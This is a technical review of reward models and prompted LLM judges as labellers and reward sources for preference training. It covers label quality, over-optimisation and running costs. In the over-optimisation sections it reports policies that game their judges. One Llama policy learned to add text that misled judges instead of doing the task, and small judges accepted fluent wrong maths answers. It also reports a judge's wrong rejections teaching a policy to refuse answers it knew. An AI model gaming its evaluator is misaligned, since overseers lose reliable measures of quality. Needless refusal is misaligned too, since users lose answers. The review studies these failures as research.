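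The quality of the chosen responses depends on both the judge and the number of responses it chooses from. Suppose that true quality and the judge's scores both follow normal distributions, with a correlation of 0.8. On average, the highest-scoring of five responses is then 0.8 × 1.16 = 0.93 standard deviations better than a typical response. With a correlation of 0.6, the figure is 0.70 for five responses and 0.85 for eight. A weaker judge can therefore make up much of the difference by choosing from more responses, so a fair comparison must give both judges the same number.

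### ArmoRM against other trained judges

The best-known result for ArmoRM as a labeller comes from Meng and colleagues, who introduced SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. SimPO trains on the average log-probability per token, which removes an incentive to write longer responses. They first labelled Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses with PairRM, an earlier trained judge, and later switched to ArmoRM.

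| Test | Starting model | SimPO, PairRM labels | SimPO, ArmoRM labels | DPO, PairRM labels | DPO, ArmoRM labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 26.0 | 44.7 | 53.7 | 40.3 | 48.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 22.3 | 33.8 | 36.5 | 32.6 | 35.2 |
| Average of six tests with fixed answers | 66.9 | 65.3 | 67.7 | 65.9 | 66.3 |
| GSM8K (one of the six) | 68.7 | 50.7 | 55.7 | 49.8 | 54.5 |

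The judge accounts for only part of SimPO's nine-point gain on AlpacaEval, because Meng and colleagues also changed two of SimPO's training settings. But all nine training methods they tried did better on AlpacaEval with ArmoRM's labels, by 1.0 to 11.2 points. All nine also had higher average scores on the six fixed-answer tests, which don't use GPT-4 as a grader. ArmoRM was clearly the better labeller of the two, but both are trained judges, so the experiment cannot show how a prompted judge would have done.

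The learning rate affected SimPO's win rate as much as the judge did. With ArmoRM's labels and half the learning rate, the win rate was 44.6%, almost exactly what PairRM's labels had given at the full rate. But the lower rate preserved most of the model's maths ability. On a version of GSM8K without worked examples, the starting model scored 78.5, the model trained at the lower rate 77.0 and the released model 57.4. A comparison of two labellers can therefore mislead if researchers tune the training for only one.

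*Thinking LLMs* compares ArmoRM with the Self-Taught Evaluator, a trained generative judge built on Llama-3-70B with almost nine times as many parameters. The Self-Taught Evaluator compares two responses at a time and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. For each prompt, it compared all 28 pairs among the eight responses in both orders, which took 56 verdicts, while ArmoRM needed only eight scores. The researchers converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

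The researchers mainly wanted to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to write hidden thoughts before its response. The judge scored only the response. For comparison, they trained a version that responded directly. Each round of training used 5,000 new prompts written by a language model. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Policy | Labels from | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
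|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With thoughts | ArmoRM | 17.3 | 33.8 | 44.1 | 49.8 | 51.1 |
| With thoughts | Self-Taught Evaluator | 17.3 | 32.0 | 40.2 | 47.6 | 46.8 |
| Direct | ArmoRM | 24.9 | 35.3 | 43.2 | 45.7 | 48.1 |
| Direct | Self-Taught Evaluator | 24.9 | 34.8 | 40.3 | 43.6 | 42.6 |

ArmoRM's labels gave the better policy in every round. Its lead grew in the fourth and last round because the policies trained on the larger judge's labels got slightly worse. Meng and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 1.4 points for similar models' win rates on this test, so the early gaps could be due to chance, but the last round's gaps of 4.3 and 5.5 points probably are not.

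### The closest direct test

Viswanathan and colleagues compared reward models and prompted judges as labellers for the same policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. ArmoRM represented the reward models together with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, an ordinary single-score model from 2024 (Skywork-27B below). The prompted judge was always Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, used in three ways:

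- The plain judge rated each response from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 ratings.
- The four-aspect judge rated instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty separately from 1 to 5, and the average was the score.
- The checklist judge rated how well the response met each item on a list written for that request, again averaging 25 ratings per item. Where an item was something a program could check, such as how often a letter appears, the score also included the program's result.

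| Labels from | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 81.2 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Skywork-27B | 76.4 | 82.0 | 79.4 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| Plain prompted judge | 75.2 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Four-aspect prompted judge | 74.6 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 47.9 | 38.7 |
| Checklist judge | 78.6 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

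The first three benchmarks test whether a response obeys the constraints in a request. The last two columns use the versions that control for style and length. (Skywork-27B's IFEval figure is the average of its four published component scores. The paper's own average, 76.0, does not match them.)

ArmoRM's labels led to higher scores than the plain judge's on four of the five benchmarks, with the largest gap, 7.4 points, on InFoBench. The plain judge was 0.3 points ahead on FollowBench, but the two were level, at 70.4 and 70.3, on a stricter FollowBench measure that counts only responses that meet every constraint. They were also level on Arena-Hard without style control.

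The plain judge seems to do poorly because it overlooks obvious faults when asked only for a general rating. Noise is not the cause, since each score was an average of 25 ratings. When a user asked for a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?", the plain judge gave 100 both to a correct translation and to a jumble of words from several languages. The checklist judge gave them 95.2 and 0. Skywork-27B also separated those two correctly, but it gave 33.1 and 8.0 to two good sentences containing the word "dense". In a preference pair, such a gap trains the policy on a difference that doesn't matter to users.

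ArmoRM's lead over the four-aspect judge is less clear. Its labels did better on the three constraint benchmarks and slightly worse on the two general ones. Skywork-27B had the best results on the general benchmarks but the worst on FollowBench. Only the checklist labels improved the starting model on all five benchmarks.

The protocol used with the prompted judge mattered more than the choice between a prompted judge and a trained reward model. Policies trained on labels from the same 72-billion-parameter judge scored 76.1, 80.0 and 84.1 on InFoBench, depending on the protocol. The policy trained on ArmoRM's labels scored 83.5, within that range.

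The checklist judge combined a prompted model with checking programs, and the programs account for only part of its advantage. On the strict FollowBench measure, the starting model scored 71.4. Training on checklist labels raised this to 73.8 with the prompted model alone, 73.6 with the programs alone and 75.3 with both.

How the checklists were written also mattered. In the main experiment, the model that wrote them first read several responses of varying quality and listed the ways they could fail. When the model wrote checklists from the request alone, the trained policy did just as well on InFoBench but scored slightly below the starting model on IFEval.

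The checklist judge labeled better training data than ArmoRM, even though it is less accurate at judging responses. It averages 82.7 on the four categories of RewardBench, and ArmoRM averages 90.4. Its weakest category was Safety, where it scored 71.4 against ArmoRM's 90.5, and Viswanathan and colleagues warn that it is no substitute for safety training. The accuracy comparison is slightly unfair to the checklist judge, because its RewardBench checklists came from the request alone.

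The experiment covers one small policy, and the prompted judge is a 2024 model without a reasoning mode. A current model might catch a garbled translation, even with a plain prompt.

A smaller experiment found almost no difference between the two kinds. In *ICON²*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train two models on pairs labelled either by ArmoRM or by the model itself, prompted to rate its own responses. Llama-3-8B reached a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval of 16.5% with ArmoRM's labels and 16.0% with its own, while Qwen2-7B reached 17.2% and 16.5%. ArmoRM's labels were also ahead by about half a point on Arena-Hard for both models. These gaps are too small to mean much. The models started at only 5.6% and 10.0% on AlpacaEval, and perhaps any reasonable judge can find useful pairs among the responses of models that weak.

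In the same paper, policies trained on GPT-4's labels did worse, at 12.7% and 16.3%. These results are weak evidence about GPT-4 as a judge, because the labelled responses also differed. GPT-4's labels came from the UltraFeedback dataset, where other models wrote the responses, while ArmoRM labelled pairs of the policy's own responses.

### Rubric-based judges in 2026

Two papers from 2026 repeat the experiment of Viswanathan and colleagues with newer judges that write criteria before giving a verdict. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, built a judge called Rubric-ARM from two copies of Qwen3-8B. One copy writes a rubric (a list of criteria) for the request, and the other uses it to compare two responses. The researchers trained one copy at a time with reinforcement learning, keeping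 the other fixed and giving a reward when the final verdict matched the recorded preference. To label training data, they ran each comparison with the responses in both orders and discarded pairs with contradictory verdicts.

The other paper is by Chen and colleagues, whose RightDiff judge lists the differences between two responses before it writes criteria. Both judges labelled pairs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table uses Arena-Hard without style control because that is the version available for RightDiff.

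| Labels from | Kind of judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| ArmoRM | reward model | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Skywork-27B | reward model | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| Plain Qwen2.5-72B | prompted | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B with checklists | prompted, with programs | 54.6 | 37.1 |
| RightDiff, 4 billion parameters | trained generative | 53.8 | 41.6 |
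| RightDiff, 8 billion parameters | trained generative | 56.4 | 42.5 |
| Rubric-ARM | trained generative | 57.8 | 42.5 |

The trained generative judges have the highest scores, but Skywork-27B, an ordinary reward model from 2024, is close behind and does about as well as the smaller RightDiff. ArmoRM was not a competitive source of labels. Rubric-ARM also leads on IFEval, scoring 80.4 compared with 78.6 for checklists and 76.0 for ArmoRM. Repeating the labelling and training over several rounds raised Rubric-ARM's scores further, to 58.8 on Arena-Hard and 44.0 on AlpacaEval.

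Both papers copied the results for ArmoRM, Skywork-27B and the prompted judges from earlier work rather than running these judges again, so these results do not confirm the findings of Viswanathan and colleagues. Chen and colleagues describe the plain prompted judge as GPT-4o, but its scores are identical to those of the Qwen judge in the original experiment. The comparison therefore provides no evidence about GPT-4o as a labeller.

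Copied scores can also mislead because evaluation setups differ. When Xu and colleagues ran InFoBench, the starting model scored 76.0 instead of the published 78.1, and the policy trained on checklist labels scored 81.5 instead of 84.1. Rubric-ARM's policy scored 83.7, close to the copied 83.5 for ArmoRM's policy. If ArmoRM's policy would also have scored about two points lower in the new setup, Rubric-ARM's policy is about two points ahead.

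These comparisons don't include a strong prompted judge. Xu and colleagues did not train a policy on labels from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they did measure its accuracy as a prompted judge. Across ten sets of preference pairs, it averaged 78.5, compared with 74.8 for Rubric-ARM, or 76.2 when Rubric-ARM took a majority vote of five verdicts. Accuracy was a poor predictor of the value of ArmoRM's labels, so Gemini's higher accuracy is only weak evidence that its labels would be better training data.

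### When the labeller and the grader share preferences

Meng and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to grade AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, as did *Thinking LLMs*. If a judge and a grader both rate responses higher for a trait unrelated to quality, training on the judge's labels will raise the grader's scores without improving the responses.

Even a slight preference can have a large effect. Suppose half of a policy's responses use bullet points, and the judge likes them a little, so that they make up 55% of the chosen responses and 50% of the rejected ones. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the formula from *What Matters in Data for DPO?* gives

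0.5 × 1.1¹⁰ / (0.5 × 1.1¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰) = 0.88

so 88% of the trained policy's responses would use bullet points. Training in practice usually stops well short of this limit, but the direction is the same. A grader that also likes bullet points would report an improvement, and a grader that dislikes them would report a decline.

ArmoRM could easily have learned GPT-4's preferences, because GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback were its largest source of training data. The Self-Taught Evaluator was built on Llama, and the prompted judge of Viswanathan and colleagues was a Qwen model. Some of ArmoRM's lead over the other two on AlpacaEval may therefore come from sharing the grader's preferences, though nobody has measured how much.

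Checklists have a similar advantage on InFoBench, where a GPT-4 grader answers yes-or-no questions about the parts of each instruction, almost exactly as the checklist judge does. A policy trained to satisfy one list of separate requirements should do well on another, even if users care more about something on neither list.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, the labeller and the grader were the same model. With a small, weak reward model based on DeBERTa in both roles, some policies won more than 90% of comparisons with their starting model, while their accuracy on seven standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. With a current reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, win rates for one of the policies were 50% to 60%. The experiments also used GPT-5 models as labellers, but each judge's win rates come from its own verdicts, so win rates from Skywork and GPT-5 are on different scales and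 cannot show which judge gave the better labels.

IFEval avoids this problem because programs check its constraints, such as a minimum number of words. Policies trained on the reward models' labels scored 76.0 and 76.4, while those trained on labels from the plain and four-aspect prompted judges scored 75.2 and 74.6. The reward models still lead, but by much less than ArmoRM led the plain judge on AlpacaEval, and all four policies did worse than the starting model. Viswanathan and colleagues note that IFEval scores varied between training runs and that small differences are probably noise. Checklists' 2.6-point lead over ArmoRM is more convincing, although the checklist judge also uses checking programs, which may have prepared the policy for this kind of test. IFEval also measures only whether a response meets constraints that programs can check, not whether it is useful.

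Human votes are a better check on overall quality. Meng and colleagues used ArmoRM's labels and SimPO to train Google's Gemma-2-9B-it. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 51.1% to 72.4%, while its scores on maths and general knowledge changed by less than a point. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on responses, the trained model ranked 25th, compared with 36th for the original, and first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The improvement therefore appeared in human votes as well as in GPT-4's judgements. However, no prompted judge labelled data for the same model, and the larger experiment by Frick and colleagues, in which people also voted on the trained policies, included only reward models.

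## What happens when a model is optimised against the judge?

Optimising responses against either kind of judge can raise the judge's score while the responses get worse. Picking the best of 16 responses usually works well with a good reward model. Long reinforcement learning runs are riskier, and have produced policies that fool small trained judges, reasoning judges and prompted judges, including large prompted models that weren't used in the training. Nobody has yet compared a strong reward model with a strong prompted judge under the same conditions.

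### Why picking the highest score finds the judge's mistakes

A response can get the highest score because it is the best or because the judge overrates it. The more responses a developer samples, the more likely the judge is to badly overrate one of them and give it the highest score.

If the judge's errors are normally distributed, sampling more responses and keeping the highest-scoring one still improves quality on average, though quality rises less than the scores do. Over-optimisation occurs when the judge scores some bad responses above all the good ones.

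Suppose that 99% of a policy's responses are ordinary, with true quality spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that the judge ranks these perfectly. The other 1% are worthless but contain something that earns them the top score. This judge ranks two random responses correctly about 98% of the time. In best-of-N sampling, the average quality of the chosen response is

0.99ᴺ × 100 × N / (N + 1)

The first factor is the chance that the sample contains no worthless response, and the rest is the average quality of the best of N ordinary responses.

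| Responses sampled | Chance of at least one worthless response | Average quality of the chosen response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 49.5 |
| 4 | 4% | 76.8 |
| 10 | 10% | 82.2 |
| 16 | 15% | 80.1 |
| 64 | 47% | 51.8 |
| 256 | 92% | 7.6 |

When the judge picks the best of several responses, the quality of its choice peaks at about 10 responses and then collapses as more are added, while the judge's score for the chosen response keeps rising. This collapse can't be predicted from the judge's 98% accuracy.

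Real reward models can show the same pattern. On coding problems, many of the models Frick and colleagues tested chose worse responses as the number of candidates rose towards 32. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares three reward models with up to 405 candidates, using a separate "gold" reward model as a stand-in for human preference. Of the three, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model gave its chosen responses the highest scores, but the gold model scored those responses lowest.

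Reinforcement learning can go further than best-of-N because the policy learns to produce the overrated responses. Researchers measure how far a policy has moved from the original model with the KL divergence, which is zero when the two produce the same responses with the same probabilities. For best-of-N it is usually given as

KL = log N − (N − 1) / N

Choosing the best of 16 responses gives a KL divergence from the original model of 1.8 nats, and choosing the best of 405 gives 5.0. Reaching 14 nats this way would take more than three million responses, but a policy can move that far in a short training run.

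### Good scores overall, poor choices within a prompt

Best-of-N depends only on how the judge's scores differ between responses to the same prompt. A judge might give 90 to every answer to an easy question and 40 to every answer to a hard one. Its scores would correlate with quality across the whole dataset, because answers to easy questions are usually better, but they would not help to choose between two answers to the same question.

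*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a milder form of this problem with GPT-5 as the judge. GPT-5 rated four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with stored reference scores across all responses, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Choosing the highest-rated response achieved 21% of the improvement over a random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

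Most of the variation in scores was between prompts: 74% for the judge and 81% for the reference. The part of the overall correlation that comes from differences within prompts is therefore about

√(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27 = 0.06

The remaining 0.41 reflects agreement about which prompts got better answers, which is useless for best-of-N.

Ties also made the choice harder. GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 possible ratings, and it gave two responses to the same prompt the same rating 67% of the time. Suppose four responses have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives them all the same rating, the choice is random and the chosen response has an average quality of 0.74, even if the judge correctly rates these responses higher than those to most other prompts.

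GPT-5 could often tell tied responses apart when it saw them together. Landesberg had it compare 7,000 pairs directly, which reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. Some of these pairs included a deliberately bad response, which made the task easier, and the gain did not always hold in stricter tests with four responses. The pointwise ratings came from single calls at temperature 0, and averaging several ratings would probably have improved them.

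An ordinary reward model has an advantage here, both because its decimal scores almost never tie and because the Bradley-Terry loss trains it only on differences between responses to the same prompt. Choosing among several responses is still difficult. In *RMGAP* (2026), which tests how well reward models handle diverse preferences, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B picked the right response in 70% of pairs, but no model picked the best of four responses more than about 49% of the time.

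Tied scores also matter in reinforcement learning. Most of the experiments below use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples a group of responses to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If every response in the group has the same score, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

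In their September 2026 work on checklists, Zhang and colleagues also tested whether 0-to-10 ratings help training by reducing ties. They used GRPO to train two small Qwen models on medical and scientific questions. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, ratings were less accurate than yes/no answers in all four settings, yet they led to a better policy in seven of eight comparisons. On one set of research questions, the score rose from 0.557 to 0.589, but most of the other gains were smaller. The grader was gpt-oss-120b, a larger model from the same family as the judge. With a weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B, ratings led to a better policy in only three of eight comparisons. Fewer ties therefore seem to help if the judge is good enough to make the extra distinctions meaningful.

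### Do benchmark scores predict the result?

Reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 predict their best-of-N results well. Malik and colleagues used Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model without preference training, to generate 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests. Each of 113 reward models then chose one response per prompt. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose.

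Reinforcement learning was less predictable. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting model with each of 17 reward models, using an older reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation). Very weak reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.5 produced policies that were about equally good. These policies matched a version of the starting model trained with DPO, which averaged 60.3 on nine tests, up from 54.1 before training.

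Some reward models with high benchmark scores barely improved the policy, mainly because they were built on a different model from the policy. The policy was a Tulu model, while these reward models were built on Llama 3.1 Instruct. Both derive from the same Llama 3.1 base model, so sharing a base was not enough. These reward models still lagged when Malik and colleagues weakened the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. Results were also worse when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in the reinforcement learning.

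Malik and colleagues recommend applying a top reward model's training recipe to one's own base model instead of downloading the highest-scoring reward model. They did not establish why it helps for the reward model and the policy to share a base model, but a reward model may judge most reliably when the responses resemble those its own base model would write. Best-of-16 results stayed in line with benchmark scores, perhaps because choosing among 16 samples keeps the responses close to what the policy normally writes.

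Prompted judges rarely share the policy's lineage, since most developers who use GPT or Claude as a judge are training a different model. Malik and colleagues trained policies only with reward models, so it is unknown whether this mismatch does similar damage when the judge is a prompted model.

Frick and colleagues' experiment with human votes tests quality more directly, but it used DPO on a fixed set of pairs, which leaves less room for over-optimisation. Llama-3.1-8B had an Arena score of 1178 before DPO. The policy trained with ArmoRM reached 1189, a gain within the margin of error, and the best policy, trained with Athene-RM-70B, reached 1216. Four of the nine trained policies scored slightly below the original model, including the one trained with Nemotron-4-340B, by far the largest reward model in the experiment.

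Accuracy on individual human votes was the best predictor of these results. A reward model's ability to rank 20 language models correctly, which is one of ArmoRM's strengths, had almost no relation to the quality of the policy. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with policy quality.

A reward model's performance in its weaker categories predicted the outcome better than its average performance did, with a correlation of up to 0.80 across the nine policies. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. This fits the best-of-N example, in which 1% of responses ruined an otherwise perfect judge.

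### Small prompted judges as the reward

Prompted judges can also be over-optimised. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on school maths problems. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, and the reward came from the probability that it would call the solution correct. The table shows results for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy after 150 steps, on problems it had not trained on.

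| Prompted judge | Policy's accuracy, start and end | Answers the judge accepts, start and end |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1B | 33%, 2% | 62%, 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 33%, 9% | 68%, 100% |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 33%, 11% | 60%, 91% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 33%, 25% | 57%, 91% |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 33%, 21% | 59%, 94% |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 33%, 30% | 60%, 88% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 33%, 33% | 47%, 58% |

The judges accepted more answers in every case, but the policy was never more accurate at the end than at the start. Wang also trained the policies with the correct answers as the reward. The larger, 1.5-billion-parameter policy then improved by 5.4 points, while the smaller one showed no clear gain. The judges therefore did not cause the smaller policy's failure to improve, but they do seem to have caused its falls in accuracy.

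Judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers before training were fooled less, as were larger judges compared with smaller ones in the same model family. Judges of similar size from different families still varied widely in how much they were fooled. The wrong answers that fooled judges were often fluent solutions with one mistake, such as a wrong final sum.

Self-judging has the same weakness. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on school maths against their own judgements, with reasoning suppressed. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%. Models that were not involved in the training also accepted the errors. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges accepted 55% of them, even when all the judges had to agree.

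A current frontier model would catch nearly all mistakes in school maths, but these experiments suggest what could happen on problems that are as hard for a frontier judge as school maths is for a small one.

### Do reasoning judges resist better?

Reasoning makes judges more accurate on many benchmarks, so it might also make them harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using gpt-oss-120b, a prompted reasoning model, as the gold-standard judge. It rated about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its ratings. They trained some to output a rating immediately and others to imitate the gold-standard judge's reasoning, then trained the second group further with reinforcement learning.

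The researchers used these judges to train three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO. They then had the gold-standard judge rate the policies on 1,000 new prompts. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold standard before policy training (100 is perfect) and the outcome of the training.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' gold-standard ratings |
|---|---|---|
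| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | rose, then fell |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 86.0 | stayed low or fell |
| Qwen3-4B, imitated reasoning | 85.9 | kept rising |
| Qwen3-8B, imitated reasoning | 89.3 | kept rising |

Almost all the policies eventually got close to the highest possible rating from the judge that trained them, but the gold-standard ratings of those trained with non-reasoning judges collapsed. A larger judge delayed the collapse, but neither that nor a KL penalty prevented it. A judge's agreement with the gold standard was a poor predictor of how well its policies would be rated by that standard. The 4-billion-parameter judge that had imitated reasoning agreed with it slightly less often than the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning, but its policies got much better gold-standard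 ratings.

Those ratings were misleading. Progress was slow for 700 to 1,000 steps and then suddenly sped up. The researchers read the Llama policy's responses and found that it had learned to deceive judges. In over 100 examples they checked, it did not do what the user asked and instead added text that misled the judge about what a good response would be. Changes to the gold-standard judge's instructions, including some aimed at this behaviour, did not fix the problem.

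The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no role in the training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, which GPT-4.1 judged, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). A version trained with a pairwise reasoning judge also came close to o3 on the harder general prompts. The two Qwen policies did not do as well on Arena-Hard. A high score from a prompted judge is therefore weak evidence of quality if the policy was trained by reinforcement learning against another judge and nobody has read its responses.

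A second experiment found nearly the opposite about reasoning. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories using DPO on pairs sampled continually from the current policy. Their gold-standard judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on Reddit votes to answer without reasoning. Smaller judges that reasoned first were more accurate on a fixed test set, but those that answered immediately produced better policies in seven of eight comparisons, according to the gold-standard judge. Policies trained with the immediate-answer judges also fell less from their peak ratings, by 60 points on average compared with 130.

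Training the judge for longer could also make it less useful for training a policy. One reasoning judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 training steps to 82.3% after 300, but the policy trained with the 250-step version was better.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges were trained only by reinforcement learning, and judges trained that way also failed in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. In both experiments, the winning judges were most like the gold-standard judge in whether they reasoned first or answered immediately. They may have won because they favoured the same responses as the gold-standard judge and missed the same flaws. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare the stories, it chose those from the immediate-answer judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories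 those judges rated best began with the same line.

### Which mistakes does the policy learn?

Some of a judge's mistakes spread further than others. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) studied this in 814 reinforcement learning runs with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The policies were asked short factual questions and received 1 point for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for saying "I don't know".

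When a judge wrongly accepted an answer, the effect was mostly limited to that question. A judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did on training questions, but only 3 points more often on new ones, because the policy had mostly memorised the accepted mistakes. The benefit of a judge's knowledge also transferred little. Even training with the correct answers fixed only about one additional answer per hundred new questions.

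Wrongly rejecting a whole category of answers did far more damage. The training set of 750 questions included 12 about capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire, that Llama answered correctly. A prompted Qwen3.5-9B judge rejected 11 of the 12. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known, none of which had appeared in training, but still named present-day capitals. It had not forgotten the answers, because when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused capitals right.

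The judge gave these answers high probabilities of being correct, such as 96% for "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic. But at its normal threshold it accepted so many wrong answers that the policy never learned to say "I don't know", so Yue and Vance also tested stricter thresholds, including the one in this example, which required a probability above 98%.

To check the cause, they copied a judge's verdicts and changed only those for the 12 answers. With a moderate threshold, Llama refused 5% of the former capitals when the grader accepted all 12 and 90% when it rejected them all. Neither the policy's accuracy nor its overall refusal rate revealed the problem. A majority vote of five judges did not prevent it either, because the judges doubted the same answers.

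A trained reward model could also cause excessive refusals, although Yue and Vance did not test one. Even an answer key caused them when it was too strict about wording, so the effect seems to depend on the pattern of wrong rejections, regardless of what produces them. Their results cover only short factual questions, and an attempt to find the same effect in a different refusal task was inconclusive.

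Training with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge caused no loss in the policy's ability to name former capitals. Yue and Vance also trained policies without a judge. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model and rewarded the policy for giving the most common one, or for saying "I don't know" if fewer than 20 agreed. This worked almost as well as using the answer key, and the policies still named about 90% of the former capitals.

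### Does either kind hold up better?

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to a matched test, in *RRC*. They trained ordinary reward models and generative judges from the same Llama models on the same 40,500 preference labels, then used each kind to train Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO. The generative judge's reward was either its probability that a response was better than a reference response, or a count of the response's wins against other sampled responses. The table gives AlpacaEval scores for policies that reasoned before responding.

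| Reward | 3B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 30.5 | 33.2 |
| Generative judge, probability | 31.4 | 35.8 |
| Generative judge, number of wins | 36.4 | 38.7 |

The generative judge was only slightly better than the reward model when it supplied a probability, but clearly better when it ranked the responses. Part of the gain may come from ranking itself, since the main experiment did not test the reward model with its scores converted into ranks. The generative judge was also trained on human-written explanations, which the reward model was not. The results cover only the finished policies, so they do not show whether either judge would have delayed over-optimisation in a longer run.

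In a small comparison, Raychev and colleagues used Qwen3-4B as a reasoning judge, both with training for the task and with prompting alone. The policy optimised against the trained judge peaked at a gold-standard rating of 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when the prompted judge's policy was at 542. When the judges did not reason, the trained judge's policy stayed ahead throughout. Liu and colleagues found that an untrained Qwen3 reasoning judge improved their policies very little.

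There is no good evidence that either reward models or prompted language models are safer to optimise against. Larger judges usually withstood optimisation better than smaller ones of the same type, which may favour prompted frontier models, since most open reward models are much smaller. But a policy with 8 billion parameters fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, which are large prompted models. A fair test would train one policy against a current reward model such as Skywork-Reward-V2 and another against a current prompted model such as GPT-5.6, continue until the judges' scores stopped rising, and have people rate the responses throughout training.

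## What does each kind cost to run?

A reward model is far cheaper to run than a strong prompted judge. An 8-billion-parameter reward model can score 300,000 responses in about seven hours on one GPU, which might cost $14 to rent. A frontier model costs from several hundred to tens of thousands of dollars for the same job, depending on the protocol. The smallest hosted models are nearly as cheap as the reward model, at about $20. Developers can also combine the two kinds by using the prompted judge only where the reward model's scores are uncertain.

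### Where the cost comes from

A language model processes its whole input in a single forward pass, meaning one run through the network. It then writes its output one token at a time, and each new token needs another, smaller pass. A reward model needs only the first pass, because its added layer produces the score directly. A prompted judge has to process instructions as well as the request and the response, and then write its judgment token by token.

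A short explanation and a rating might take 100 output tokens, and reasoning can take ten times as many. *CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge wrote about 900 tokens per comparison on RewardBench and 1,100 on RM-Bench. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists output tokens at five times the price of input tokens for its newest models, and OpenAI's *Pricing* lists them at five or six times the price for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models.

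Developers can make a judge faster by limiting how much it writes. The judges in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) generate one token per criterion, and the score comes from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". In *Judging in Latent Space* (2026), a trained generative judge with 8 billion parameters made 1,628 comparisons in 46 seconds, writing 50 tokens for each. At the same speed per token, writing 1,000 tokens for each would take over 15 minutes.

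### Labelling the responses to 60,000 prompts

Suppose a developer has 60,000 prompts with five responses each and wants to build preference pairs. ArmoRM needs one forward pass per response, or 300,000 in all, and a pointwise prompted judge needs the same number of calls. Five responses form ten pairs, so a pairwise judge given every pair in both orders needs 20 calls per prompt, or 1.2 million in all.

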